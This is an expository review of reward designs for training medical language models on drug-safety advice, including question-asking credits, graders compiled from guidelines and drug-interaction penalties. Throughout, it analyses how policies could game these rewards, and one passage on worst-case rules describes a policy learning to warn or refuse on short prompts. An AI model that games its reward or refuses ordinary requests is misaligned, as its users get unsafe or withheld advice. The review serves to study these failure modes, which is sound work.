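Suppose the 71-year-old writes only, "I'm 71 and my knee hurts. What can I take?" *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls such a request underspecified rather than ambiguous. A careful reader can see from the text that an ambiguous request has several possible readings, but this one has a single clear reading, and nothing in it shows that he left out his warfarin. The grader's search for interactions returns nothing, just as it would if he took no other drugs.

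One option is to assume that anything unmentioned is normal, as MedCalc-Bench does. Vera Zúñiga tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators, with a simulated clinician available to answer questions. Asking about every missing input gave the right risk category in 99.4% of cases. Assuming missing inputs were normal gave the right category in 91.2% of cases and put 8.5% of patients in a lower-risk category than the true one. The synthetic cases had facts removed on purpose, but real notes also have gaps. In 584 published case reports, the documented facts were enough to determine the risk category only 52% of the time.

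A reward rule that assumes unmentioned details are normal favours "take ibuprofen 400 mg" for anyone who doesn't mention their kidneys or other drugs. The policy gains no reward by asking about them, because the immediate answer already earns full marks, so its advice would be least cautious for the patients who say least about themselves.

The opposite rule is to assume the worst. Vera Zúñiga used a mild form of it. When the simulated clinician could not supply an answer, he assigned the highest-risk category still possible. With an unreliable clinician, this put 9.6% to 12.9% of patients in too high a category. He regards this as erring on the safe side, which is reasonable for emergency triage. For a sore knee, the same rule would forbid ibuprofen to the healthy 30-year-old until he had ruled out kidney disease, ulcers, anticoagulants and much else. Few drugs would pass, and the policy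 would learn to warn or refuse whenever a prompt was short.

The remaining choice is to reward the policy for asking. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this with simulated patients whose findings stay hidden until the policy asks about them. One of their three tasks is deciding whether to refill a prescription, including one for an NSAID. The basic reward is

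reward = value of the final action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

Whether a policy learns to ask under this rule depends on how heavily the grader penalizes harm. In a made-up example, ibuprofen scores 1 for a patient who can take it and 0 for one who can't, while paracetamol (acetaminophen) scores 0.8 for either. Let p be the share of patients sending this prompt who can't take ibuprofen, and assume one question is enough to identify them. Recommending ibuprofen at once scores 1 − p on average. Asking first scores 1 − p + 0.8p, minus 0.03 for the question, which is higher only if p is above 3.75%. If giving ibuprofen to the wrong patient scores −4 instead of 0, asking first scores higher once p exceeds about 0.6%.

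Murphy and Saenz trained a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, with GRPO. Under the basic reward, the average score often rose while the policy got worse at gathering information. It tended to ask one question or commit too early, and it failed on rare high-risk cases. They then added a credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's hidden state:

training reward = basic reward + λ × total reduction in uncertainty

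Here λ sets the size of the credit. On the diagnostic task, the credit improved the average score on new cases over three training runs and prevented the collapse on high-risk cases, though only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. A version that trained question-asking separately instead asked too many questions about patients with minor problems. *ProMed* (2025) also uses information gain to reward a medical model's questions.

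Some facts about a patient don't affect the advice. If the 71-year-old has mentioned warfarin, ibuprofen is a poor choice whatever his kidney function, yet a question about his kidneys would still earn the credit. Vera Zúñiga's more precise test uses code to work out which risk categories are still possible given the unknowns, and requests only facts that could change the category. It was as accurate as asking about everything (99.4%), but needed 0.92 questions per case instead of 1.78.

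A grader could do the same by running the lookup with each possible value of the missing fact. If the verdict changes, the grader rewards a question about that fact, or conditional advice such as "ibuprofen, unless you take a blood thinner or have kidney disease". Otherwise, it gives no reward for asking. Vera Zúñiga tested the method on calculators, not as a training reward, and applying it to drugs would be harder. Many drugs have dozens of contraindications, so a short prompt almost always lacks the facts needed to rule out at least one. The grader would therefore need a cutoff for how likely or severe a danger must be to justify a question.

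The grader must also check what the policy asked. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on 1,362 patient-safety cases with a missing fact. Most of the leading closed models asked about one question per case, while the three specialist medical models almost never asked any. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, asked four or more questions in most cases but rarely identified the missing fact. A reward based on the number of questions would still score it highest.

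It is also risky to have a language model judge whether an answer shows suitable uncertainty. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and collected models' replies. Four language-model judges accepted between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. Some of the cut messages were still answerable, but the judges were more lenient relative to the clinicians when important information was missing. A policy trained on such judges could be rewarded for a vague "check with your doctor". If the developer knows which fact was removed, the grader can check whether the policy asked for it.

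### ATLAS and GeriMedBench

*Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a system that asks for missing safety facts, and GeriMedBench, a test of that skill. ATLAS stores guideline rules as a graph of drugs, conditions and risks. For each patient, it keeps the links that apply, drops those that don't, and marks links as unresolved if they depend on unreported facts. It asks first about the most severe unresolved risk, breaking ties by how many medication decisions the answer could affect. After each answer, it rebuilds the patient's graph and revises the decisions that depended on the changed links. It stops when no answer could change the plan or when it reaches its question limit. Fixed rules control all these steps, and ATLAS calls no outside language model while it runs.

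In one example, an older person with high blood pressure asks what to take for knee pain. The link between NSAIDs and kidney damage may apply to this patient, so ATLAS asks whether they have kidney disease. When the patient says yes, ATLAS moves ibuprofen to the list of drugs to avoid and recommends paracetamol.

GeriMedBench has 76 cases based on Korean and Japanese criteria for prescribing to older people. Each case hides some safety facts, and the system may ask up to three questions. It must then state what to recommend, what to avoid, what needs caution and what the alternatives are, with evidence for each claim. The strict score counts a case only if every part is right.

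| System | Correct revisions | Whole decision correct | Unsafe recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 44.2% | 23.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.7% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 7.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 40.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 35.4% | 0% | 0% |

ATLAS got 18 of the 76 cases fully right, against six for the next best system. It had more trouble using the hidden facts than finding them. It scored 73.9% on a measure of how much safety information its questions revealed, but made only 44.2% of the required revisions. On 201 other cases, where the full profile was visible from the start, ATLAS got 92.0% fully right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38.3%. Those cases came from different guidelines, so hiding the facts may not fully explain ATLAS's lower score on the 76 cases.

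ATLAS's lead in these scores may have come from asking questions or from its built-in guideline rules, since most of its competitors relied on memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the two effects. ATLAS led by only half a point in making revisions. In a blinded review of 40 cases from the two sets, though, three clinicians preferred ATLAS's output in 28 cases and Gemini's in five.

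MedGemma made no unsafe recommendations but got no case fully right, so a reward based only on avoiding unsafe drugs would give it the maximum score. GeriMedBench's separate scores for questions, revisions and final decisions would be more useful for training because they can distinguish a policy that never asks the 71-year-old about his kidneys from one that asks, learns that his eGFR is 42 and still recommends ibuprofen.

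## Rewards computed from guideline decision rules

An interaction record covers one pair of drugs. A guideline usually goes further and lists the conditions to check and what to do in each case. KDIGO's advice on metformin and the warnings on its US label, for example, combine into a small set of rules for someone with type 2 diabetes:

| eGFR | Already takes metformin | Does not take it yet |
|---|---|---|
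| 45 or above | Continue at the usual dose | Start |
| 30 to 44 | Continue at a reduced dose | Do not start |
| Below 30 | Stop | Do not start |

A decision flow is the sequence of conditions and actions a guideline uses to get from a patient's facts to a recommendation. For a patient on metformin whose eGFR has fallen to 35, the flow has three conditions (type 2 diabetes, already on metformin, eGFR between 30 and 44) and one action (reduce the dose). A grader with these flows can check a policy's reasoning as well as its final advice. It can also work out the right answer for any patient the rules cover, including patients nobody has written a test question about.

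Developers have turned guidelines into rewards by retrieving the text for a judge to read, by compiling it into a program, and by comparing the policy's reasoning with several possible flows.

### Judging each step against retrieved passages

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training such a model requires many steps labelled right or wrong, and physicians' labels are expensive. An older shortcut has a language model write several continuations from a step, then labels the step with the share of them that reach the correct answer (or simply 1 if any of them does). On hard questions this shortcut mislabels good reasoning, because a sound first step gets a low label when the model makes mistakes later.

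Yun and colleagues make the labels differently:

1. A language model writes 16 step-by-step solutions to each medical exam question.
2. A search system uses the question and a solution as its query. It takes 100 passages from each of four collections (clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the reference work StatPearls and a set of texts on rare diseases) and keeps the 32 most relevant, cut to about 3,000 tokens.
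3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, reads the passages, the question, the correct answer and the solution, and labels each step 1 or 0.
4. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to predict these labels from the passages, the question and the steps, without the correct answer.
5. The score of a whole solution is the score of its lowest-scoring step.

In one of their examples, a woman has an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes and double vision. The solution first correctly links her eye signs to thyroid disease, but its fifth step attributes the double vision to an overactive sympathetic nervous system. According to a retrieved passage, double vision occurs only with the eye disease specific to Graves' disease. The judge accepted the first two steps and rejected the last two, as the medical annotators did. The older method gave the sound early steps scores near zero.

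To test the labels more widely, Yun and colleagues had two senior medical students label 180 steps, and a physician settled the results. The judge's labels correlated with the human labels at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. The older labels' correlations fell from 0.64 and 0.70 on easy questions to 0.34 and 0.31 on hard ones. The steps came from only six questions, but the drop on hard questions is expected from how the older method works.

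The judge also had instructions to give 0 to any explanation that did not match the correct answer, so its labels partly reflect the answer key as well as the guidelines. A version of the reward model trained without any passages did better than models trained on the older labels, and adding the passages improved it further.

The main test was whether the scores help to choose among 64 solutions to the same question. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the accuracies were:

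| Policy | Average single solution | Majority vote | Highest-scoring solution | Vote weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 74.9% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on high-scoring solutions | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| Meerkat-8B, a medical model | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 80.4% |

Meerkat's accuracy rose by almost 14 points, but more than nine of those came from taking a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The middle row, which matters most for training, shows that the accuracy of a single answer fell slightly when Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on solutions picked using the scores. The scores were useful for choosing between finished answers, but Yun and colleagues did little reinforcement learning, so it is still unclear whether the scores improve a policy when used as a reward.

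### How the step grader fared on a harder test

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a grader can recognize which step of a solution is wrong, an ability it can lack even if it picks out good solutions. For each of 6,500 questions, the benchmark pairs a correct solution with one in which language models have planted errors of up to three types. The 14 error types include a changed number, an invented test result and a missing safety check, and 86 physicians reviewed the candidates. In one case, the corrupted solution includes an invented blood test result, relies on it for several more steps and still reaches the right diagnosis.

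The headline measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the wrong steps and one for recognizing the right ones.

| Grader | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark's training set | 86.6 | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% |
| Med-PRM, released version | 56.1 | 83.8% |

Med-PRM caught the most wrong steps of these four but scored lowest because it also flagged many correct steps. Zheng and colleagues don't give its false-alarm rate beside the score, but the published figures imply that it flagged roughly 60% of the correct steps in the corrupted solutions. The Qwen model trained on the benchmark flagged 4.8%.

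This result is compatible with the gains on MedQA, because the benchmark counts a step as wrong if its score is below 0.5, whereas choosing the best of 64 solutions depends only on which scores are higher. A model that scores every step too low can still rank solutions well. But Med-PRM scores a solution by its worst step, and if each correct step has a 60% chance of being marked wrong, almost every nine-step solution will contain at least one such false alarm. The ranking then depends on how low the model scores those steps, which is a noisy basis for a reward.

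After training on the benchmark, the Qwen model caught 97.5% of the steps with a wrong number, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those that skipped a prerequisite. The last two are errors of omission, so a grader that reads one step at a time finds no false statement to flag. A solution that recommends ibuprofen to the 71-year-old may contain only true statements about knee pain and still omit any question about anticoagulants. When Zheng and colleagues kept training cases with missing safety checks instead of removing them, the model caught 20 percentage points more of these errors, while the share of fully correct solutions with a false alarm rose by 1.6 percentage points.

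A high PRMScore also didn't make the Qwen model a good judge of whole answers. When Zheng and colleagues used it alone to choose the best of 64 solutions, it did worse than a majority vote in five of six tests. Weighting the vote by its scores improved results in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### Running the guideline as a program

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, do without a judge by turning each recommendation into code. They treat a recommendation as a function

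Y = f(X)

where X is the list of facts about the patient and Y is what the guideline recommends. The function is a decision tree. Each branch tests one condition, such as "eGFR below 30", and each path through the tree ends in a recommendation. The metformin table is a function of this kind with two inputs.

A language model does most of the conversion. It extracts recommendations from the documents, discards those without a concrete condition and action, writes a tree for each remaining one, and checks the trees against the source. Trees that pass this check become Python functions.

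| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Documents in the starting collection | 37,970 |
| Documents from US sources, after removal of duplicates and poor-quality text | 841 |
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 |
| Recommendations with a usable condition and action | 3,796 |
| Decision trees that passed the model's check | 2,800 |
| Working Python functions | 2,793 |

The functions can label as many patients as the developer wants. A program invents a patient by choosing a value for each input, runs the function and records the output as the correct answer. It makes sure that the invented patients cover every condition in the tree and that outcomes such as "no diagnosis" don't dominate, since a policy could otherwise score well by recommending nothing. This gave Shen and colleagues 4,963 factual questions, each about a patient with a complete set of facts. The reward for a factual question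 is

reward = 1 if the policy's answer matches f(X), and 0 if it does not

with −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Suppose the invented patient takes metformin and has an eGFR of 35. "Continue at a reduced dose" earns 1 and "continue at the usual dose" earns 0. The reasoning in between doesn't affect the reward.

### Changing one fact about the patient

A policy can answer many factual questions correctly by giving the most common answer. If most patients in its training data should stay on metformin, it may learn to recommend that without using the eGFR. Shen and colleagues therefore also wrote counterfactual questions. Each one describes a patient and states what the guideline recommends, and the policy must say what the guideline would recommend if one fact were different. Each question also omits another fact, which the policy has to infer.

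Take a patient with an eGFR of 60 for whom the guideline says "continue at the usual dose". The prompt doesn't say whether the patient already takes metformin. The policy has to work out that they do (otherwise the advice would have been "start"), change the eGFR to 35 and arrive at "continue at a reduced dose". The reward multiplies three checks, each of which is 1 or 0:

reward = [inferred hidden fact is the true one] × [f with the inferred fact gives the original recommendation] × [new answer matches f after the change]

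This directly tests patient-conditional reasoning, because the drug, the question and the rest of the profile stay the same and only the changed fact can justify a different answer. A policy that doesn't account for the eGFR will repeat "continue at the usual dose" and receive no reward.

The formula looks stricter than it is, because its middle check can never fail when the first one passes. The program produced the original recommendation by running the function on the true hidden fact, so if the policy infers that fact, running the function on it must give the same recommendation. The middle check would matter only without the first, and it would then accept any hidden fact that would produce the same recommendation.

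Some questions have more than one answer consistent with the prompt. Suppose the rule is to avoid ibuprofen if the patient takes an anticoagulant or has an eGFR below 50. The prompt gives an eGFR of 42 and the advice "avoid", omits whether the patient takes an anticoagulant, and then raises the eGFR to 80. The original advice fits both a patient on warfarin and one who takes no anticoagulant, but after the change the rule still applies only to the patient on warfarin. A careful response would explain that the answer depends on the missing information, but the reward accepts only one answer.

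The way Shen and colleagues selected questions makes this worse. They ran each function before and after the change and kept only cases in which the recommendation changed, discarding 788 of 7,993. In the ibuprofen example, the recommendation changes only if the patient takes no anticoagulant, so every remaining question of this form is about a patient who takes none. A policy can then earn the reward by treating every patient with good kidneys as if they took no warfarin. The policy is also never trained on a change that leaves the recommendation the same, so it may learn to change its advice whenever it gets a new fact. Keeping some of the 788 cases would be a simple remedy.

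### What the program added to accuracy

Shen and colleagues tried several ways of combining factual and counterfactual questions in training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, worked best with an equal mixture of the two, while GRPO produced the largest gains with factual questions. The best combination overall was fine-tuning on both kinds followed by GRPO on factual questions only. This became MedGuideX, which raised accuracy over the base model by 8.7 points on a set of published case reports and 6.9 points on MedQA.

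Shen and colleagues suggest that factual questions work better for GRPO because they resemble the benchmarks. This is plausible because the benchmarks ask for an answer about a fully described patient. The counterfactual reward may also be harder to earn, which would leave more questions on which every sampled answer gets 0 and the policy learns nothing. Questions with more than one possible hidden fact may also have added noise. The published comparison can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that counterfactual practice is useless for patient-conditional advice, because none of the benchmarks changes a patient fact to test whether the answer changes accordingly.

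The main results are averages over four benchmarks, which cover exam questions, case reports, acute abdominal conditions and emergency department diagnoses. All rows use the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% |
| Base model with retrieved guideline passages in the prompt | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the raw guideline text | 48.5% |
| GRPO with an added process reward from a judge | 56.2% |
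| MedGuideX | 58.8% |

Training the model on the plain text of the guidelines made it worse, while training it on questions generated from them made it better. This difference is large, and it is probably the most useful finding for anyone building a grounded reward.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison with the process reward, both versions used answers from the executed functions. By their own description, the process-reward version starts from the same fine-tuned model, trains on the same factual questions and keeps the reward for the final answer. It then adds a score from a language model that judges whether the reasoning agrees with a retrieved recommendation. Adding this score seems to have lowered the result by 2.6 points. One reason could be that the reward adds the scores together, so a policy can earn process credit for sensible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues'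 conclusion that running a guideline gives a more precise signal than judging reasoning against a retrieved one therefore needs more care.

Some of MedGuideX's gain may also come from the test conditions. Shen and colleagues chose the final version of the model by its validation results on the case reports and MedQA, the two benchmarks with the largest gains in points. The gains on the other two were 3.6 and 3.0 points. They also switched off the base model's thinking mode, which may have lowered its score. The benchmarks mostly test diagnosis, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would reduce a patient's metformin.

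There is some evidence that the reasoning improved too, even though the final reward did not score it. Two physicians who did not know which model had written each explanation compared MedGuideX's with GPT-5's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They judged MedGuideX's reasoning more complete in 36 of 40 comparisons and GPT-5's in three. The fine-tuning on worked solutions is probably the reason.

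### Giving credit for more than one path

A function compiled from a guideline follows one path for each patient, but good clinicians may take different ones. One might tell the 71-year-old to avoid ibuprofen because he takes warfarin, and another because his eGFR is 42. Both are right, and a process reward based on only one of these paths would penalize the other. Bhatt and Zitnik call this problem path multiplicity.

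They also describe a path–answer gap, meaning that a valid flow need not end in the answer to the question. A flow that runs from warfarin to bleeding risk to "avoid NSAIDs" follows the guideline but doesn't tell the 71-year-old what he can take, which is what he asked. A policy could get every step of that flow right and then suggest something unsuitable. In Bhatt and Zitnik's own example, which concerns chest pain, a British and a Brazilian guideline take different routes to the same advice on when to use a blood test for heart damage, and the full answer goes beyond the last step of either route.

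The GUIDER method gives one model two roles, each with its own prompt. As the controller, the model learns to reproduce the annotated reference flow for each training case and then generates four candidate flows. As the policy, it writes its own flow and a final answer without seeing the candidates. The reward requires four calculations.

The coverage s of each candidate is the share of the reference flow's steps that it contains, times a constant. The candidates' weights depend on their coverage:

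w of candidate m = exp(s of m ÷ 0.2) ÷ (sum of exp(s ÷ 0.2) over all candidates)

The process reward compares the policy's flow with each candidate, where J is the overlap between the words of the two flows:

process reward = sum over candidates of w × s × J

Finally, the total reward counts the process only if the answer is correct:

reward = A + 0.2 × A × process reward

where A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The multiplication by A deals with the path–answer gap, since a wrong answer earns 0 however good the flow looks.

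This made-up example uses two candidates instead of four, and a constant of 1. The reference flow for the 71-year-old is "takes warfarin, bleeding risk, avoid NSAIDs, paracetamol". Candidate 1 is identical to it, so its coverage is 1. Candidate 2 is "low eGFR, kidney risk, avoid NSAIDs, paracetamol", which contains two of the four reference steps, so its coverage is 0.5. The weights are 0.92 and 0.08. The two candidates share four of their ten distinct words, so their overlap is 0.4.

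| Policy's flow | Final answer | Process reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as candidate 1 (warfarin) | Correct | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Same as candidate 2 (kidneys) | Correct | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| Same as candidate 1 (warfarin) | Wrong | 0.94 | 0 |

Both flows are valid, but the kidney flow earns less than half as much process credit as the warfarin flow because coverage still depends on a single reference flow. A valid candidate that shared no steps with the reference would have a coverage of 0 and add nothing. GUIDER therefore gives more credit to variations on the annotated path than to a different valid path.

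GRPO's rescaling can make even the small gap between 1.19 and 1.08 matter. If all four sampled answers are correct and two follow each flow, the answers that follow the warfarin flow get an advantage of +1 and those that follow the kidney flow get −1. Training would then discourage the kidney flow, even though its reasoning is sound. When the group also contains wrong answers, the difference between right and wrong answers mostly determines the advantages.

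### What GUIDER achieved

Bhatt and Zitnik trained GUIDER mainly on *MedGUIDE*, a 2025 benchmark of multiple-choice questions. It uses 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres, and covers 17 types of cancer. Language models wrote the patient scenarios. The results below are for Qwen3-14B on questions not used in training. For adherence, GPT-5.4 rated how closely the model's flow follows the reference flow.

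| Training | Weighted accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, then GRPO on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and flows | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then GRPO on answers and flows | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

The middle rows show the path–answer gap. Teaching the model the reference flows raised adherence to over 71 but left accuracy far below that of the model trained on answers alone. GUIDER did well on both measures and beat three other reinforcement learning methods for medical reasoning. Among those three, the highest accuracy was 79.2 and the highest adherence, from a different method, was 70.4.

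With one candidate flow, accuracy was 77.1, lower than with answer-only training. It rose to 80.3 with two candidates and 82.5 with four, then levelled off. Bhatt and Zitnik conclude that a few flows are enough to capture path multiplicity. But averaging over more candidates would also make the reward less noisy, even if they were all versions of the same path, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two effects.

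The adherence score has the problem that GUIDER aimed to solve. GPT-5.4 compares each flow with one reference path, so a valid alternative can lose marks. A model could raise its score by learning which path the benchmark uses as the reference.

GUIDER improved only slightly on the other reinforcement learning methods outside the benchmark it trained on, and its scores remained low. It averaged 1.9 out of 5 on questions from British NICE guidelines, and the scoring guide describes a 2 as "weakly related" to the recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 on these questions, although GUIDER beat it by more than 12 points of accuracy on MedGUIDE. Most of what GUIDER learned seems to be specific to the cancer guidelines in its training data.

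### Comparing flows by their words

GUIDER's measure of overlap, J, is the number of words two flows share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Before counting, the program converts everything to lower case and removes common words, punctuation and any word of one or two characters. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that this can miss matches between different phrasings of the same thing. A false match between flows that mean different things is more dangerous, and it can happen because the program deletes "no", the signs for "less than" and "greater than", and every number below 100.

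| One flow contains | Another flow contains | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No anticoagulant | Anticoagulant | 1 |
| eGFR < 30, stop metformin | eGFR < 45, stop metformin | 1 |
| eGFR ≥ 30 | eGFR < 30 | 1 |
| Stage II cancer | Stage IV cancer | 1 |
| Reduced kidney function | Renal impairment | 0 |

The measure scores the two flows in each of the first four rows as identical, even though they would lead to different treatment for some patients. In the last row, the flows mean the same thing but are scored as having nothing in common. Most thresholds that matter for prescribing, including those for eGFR, creatinine clearance and age, are numbers below 100.

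Requiring a correct answer reduces this problem, because a policy that confuses stage II with stage IV will often choose the wrong treatment and receive no reward. But when both conditions lead to the same answer, the wrong one still gets full process credit. For example, if the policy writes that metformin must stop below an eGFR of 45 and the patient's eGFR is 25, the answer "stop" is correct and the reward reinforces the wrong threshold. The policy could then wrongly stop metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 40. It would be better to extract each condition as a variable, a comparison sign and a number, and compare them in code, as the functions in MedGuideX already do.

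### Errors in the compiled guideline

All of these rewards depend on how a language model interprets a guideline or the patients it applies to. In Med-PRM, Gemini decided which steps the passages supported. In MedGuideX, a model extracted the recommendations, wrote the trees and checked them. GUIDER starts from curated decision trees, but models wrote the patient descriptions in MedGUIDE, and the model being trained generates the candidate flows. Bhatt and Zitnik note that errors in those flows enter the reward.

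If the model that compiles the metformin rules writes "stop if eGFR is below 45" where the guideline has 30, the function still runs without error, but its labels are wrong for every patient with an eGFR between 30 and 44. For these patients, a policy receives 0 for correctly reducing the dose and 1 for stopping the drug. Counterfactual questions could make this worse, since they tend to use changes that move a patient across a threshold.

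The checks that Shen and colleagues describe would catch only some of these errors. One confirms that the code matches the tree, so it misses mistakes that the code copies from the tree. The other uses a model to compare the tree with the guideline. It rejected 996 of 3,796 trees (26%), which suggests that compilation often fails or that many recommendations are too vague to compile. The number of faulty trees it accepted is unknown. The physicians in the study judged the trained model's explanations, not the functions. Even a function that matches its guideline exactly will reproduce any recommendation that is out of date or conflicts with another guideline.

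Human review of model-generated data seems worthwhile. When Zheng and colleagues trained their step grader without the physicians' corrections, its detection rate for wrong steps fell by 6.6 points, and it raised false alarms in 5.6% of fully correct solutions, up from 2.1%. Guidelines compiled into functions are easier to review than a judge's labels, because a physician can correct a function once for every patient it will label. Reviewing MedGuideX's 2,793 functions at ten minutes each would take about 465 hours.

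## Rewards computed from contraindication and interaction records

Developers have to convert a guideline into code before a program can apply it, but an interaction database is already a list of drug pairs. A program only has to count how many pairs in an answer are on the list. Researchers in medication recommendation, where models predict the drugs for the current visit from a hospital record, have long used this count as a penalty.

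### The interaction-rate penalty

The penalty depends on the share of recommended pairs that the database lists:

interaction rate = listed pairs among the recommended drugs ÷ all pairs among them

Suppose a model recommends five drugs to the 71-year-old: warfarin, ibuprofen, lisinopril (for blood pressure), metformin and omeprazole (for stomach acid). Five drugs make ten pairs. If the database lists ibuprofen with warfarin and ibuprofen with lisinopril, the rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. A typical training objective subtracts a multiple of this rate from a measure of how well the answer matches what the doctor prescribed:

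reward = agreement with the recorded prescription − λ × interaction rate

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either.

One fault of this penalty is that it uses no information about the patient. The five drugs have a rate of 20% whether the patient's eGFR is 90 or 20. If the model recommends only ibuprofen, there are no pairs to count, so a grader for a chatbot would have to add the warfarin the patient already takes to the list. A model can also lower the rate without making the prescription safer. Adding a sixth drug with no listed interactions raises the number of pairs to 15 and cuts the rate to 13%, but the patient still takes ibuprofen with warfarin.

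The other fault is that doctors' own prescriptions contain listed pairs. Some of these combinations are worth the risk if someone monitors the patient. Others may never have been taken together, because the record usually covers a whole hospital stay. Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, trained a model with no interaction penalty on MIMIC-IV, a large set of records from a Boston hospital. Of the drug pairs in the combinations it predicted, 5.7% were on the interaction list. The figure was 12.6% on records from an Austrian intensive care unit. These rates come from the model's output rather than the prescriptions themselves, but the model had learned only to reproduce what doctors prescribed.

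The two parts of the reward therefore conflict, because copying the doctor's prescription earns credit for agreement but sometimes also a penalty. *MediRec* (2025) avoids the conflict by comparing the answer only with recorded prescriptions. A policy trained this way can learn to reproduce interactions that doctors accepted for good reasons, but also ones they overlooked.

### Adjusting the penalty or setting a limit

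In 2026, researchers tried to improve the penalty by fitting it to the patient, adjusting its weight during training, or replacing it with a limit.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RES-MR*, object that a fixed penalty treats a robust young patient with high blood pressure like a frail older one. Their method gives each drug a vector that represents its risks, learned from the contraindications in PrimeKG. For each patient, it averages the risk vectors of the drugs that the graph contraindicates for that patient. It then measures how similar the drugs in the patient's past prescriptions are to this average, and uses a chosen percentile of those similarities as the patient's risk boundary. The safety cost is

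safety cost = λ₁ × interaction rate + λ₂ × average amount by which the recommended drugs exceed the boundary

This makes the reward depend on the patient, but a past prescription is weak evidence of what a patient can tolerate. If an earlier doctor gave the 71-year-old naproxen, that can raise his boundary enough to include ibuprofen. The weight on safety also depends on the policy's recent agreement with prescriptions minus a threshold that rises throughout training. Wang and colleagues want safety to count for more once the policy is accurate, but the weight falls whenever agreement rises more slowly than the threshold.

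On MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the same hospital's records, RES-MR had an interaction rate of 10.3%, only slightly below the 10.4% of an older method, MoleRec. RES-MR had a clearer advantage in agreement, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.280 against MoleRec's 0.245. It also had the lowest score for exceeding the risk boundary, but the reward trains the policy to stay within that same boundary, so this result is partly circular.

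Li and colleagues keep the simple rate and adjust its weight. After each pass through the training data, their program measures the interaction rate of the model's predictions and compares it with a target, set at 90% of the rate before the penalty began:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured rate − target rate)

The program adjusts λ between zero and a maximum, which lowered the rate on MIMIC-IV from 5.7% to 5.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. But a constant weight of 0.1 lowered it to 4.9% with about the same accuracy. On the other two datasets, a small constant weight also did at least as well as the adjustable one. With a constant weight of 1, every model fell outside the limits that Li and colleagues had set on lost accuracy and changes in prescription size. The adjustment seems useful mainly because it can recover from a bad starting weight.

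A hard limit needs no weight. Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, leave the trained model alone and change how a program turns its scores into a prescription. For each patient, the program finds the set of drugs with the highest total score, subject to a fixed number of drugs and a maximum number of listed pairs. Fixing the number of drugs prevents the program from meeting the limit by prescribing less. The results on MIMIC-III were:

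| Limit on the interaction rate | Actual rate | Agreement with doctors (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 11.8% | 0.421 |
| 10.0% | 9.3% | 0.411 |
| 8.0% | 7.5% | 0.403 |

Agreement fell as the limit tightened, as expected if doctors prescribe some of the listed pairs on purpose. A simpler program that resolved conflicts one at a time by dropping the lower-scoring drug reached only 0.379 under the strictest limit, because it did not account for how each removal affected the rest of the prescription.

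Even the strictest limit, 8%, permits many interactions. The average prescription had about 27 drugs, which make 351 pairs, so up to 28 of those pairs could be listed interactions. The list doesn't record severity, so those 28 could include a combination that nobody should take. Agarwal and colleagues caution that "safety" in their work means only compliance with this limit.

### MedGuardBench and its near-miss cases

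A reward based only on interaction rate can't penalize ibuprofen for harming a patient's kidneys. MedGuardBench, a set of test cases by Khosravi and colleagues, has labels for this and many other dangers. The policy they train reads a patient profile and a proposed prescription, marks each of 17 risk categories as present or absent, and judges the prescription safe or unsafe. It doesn't give advice itself, but a developer could use it to grade another model's advice, although Khosravi and colleagues did not test this.

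The categories cover allergies, interactions with drugs and food, dose, kidney, liver, heart or lung impairment, bleeding, infection, pregnancy and breastfeeding, alcohol, tobacco, other substances, caffeine, weight and age. A prescription is safe only if no category applies. The benchmark has 5,001 invented scenarios about 87 common drugs, and the prescription is unsafe in 53% of the scenarios. The test set uses 11 drugs that do not appear in training, so a model can't do well on it by memorizing which drugs tend to be dangerous.

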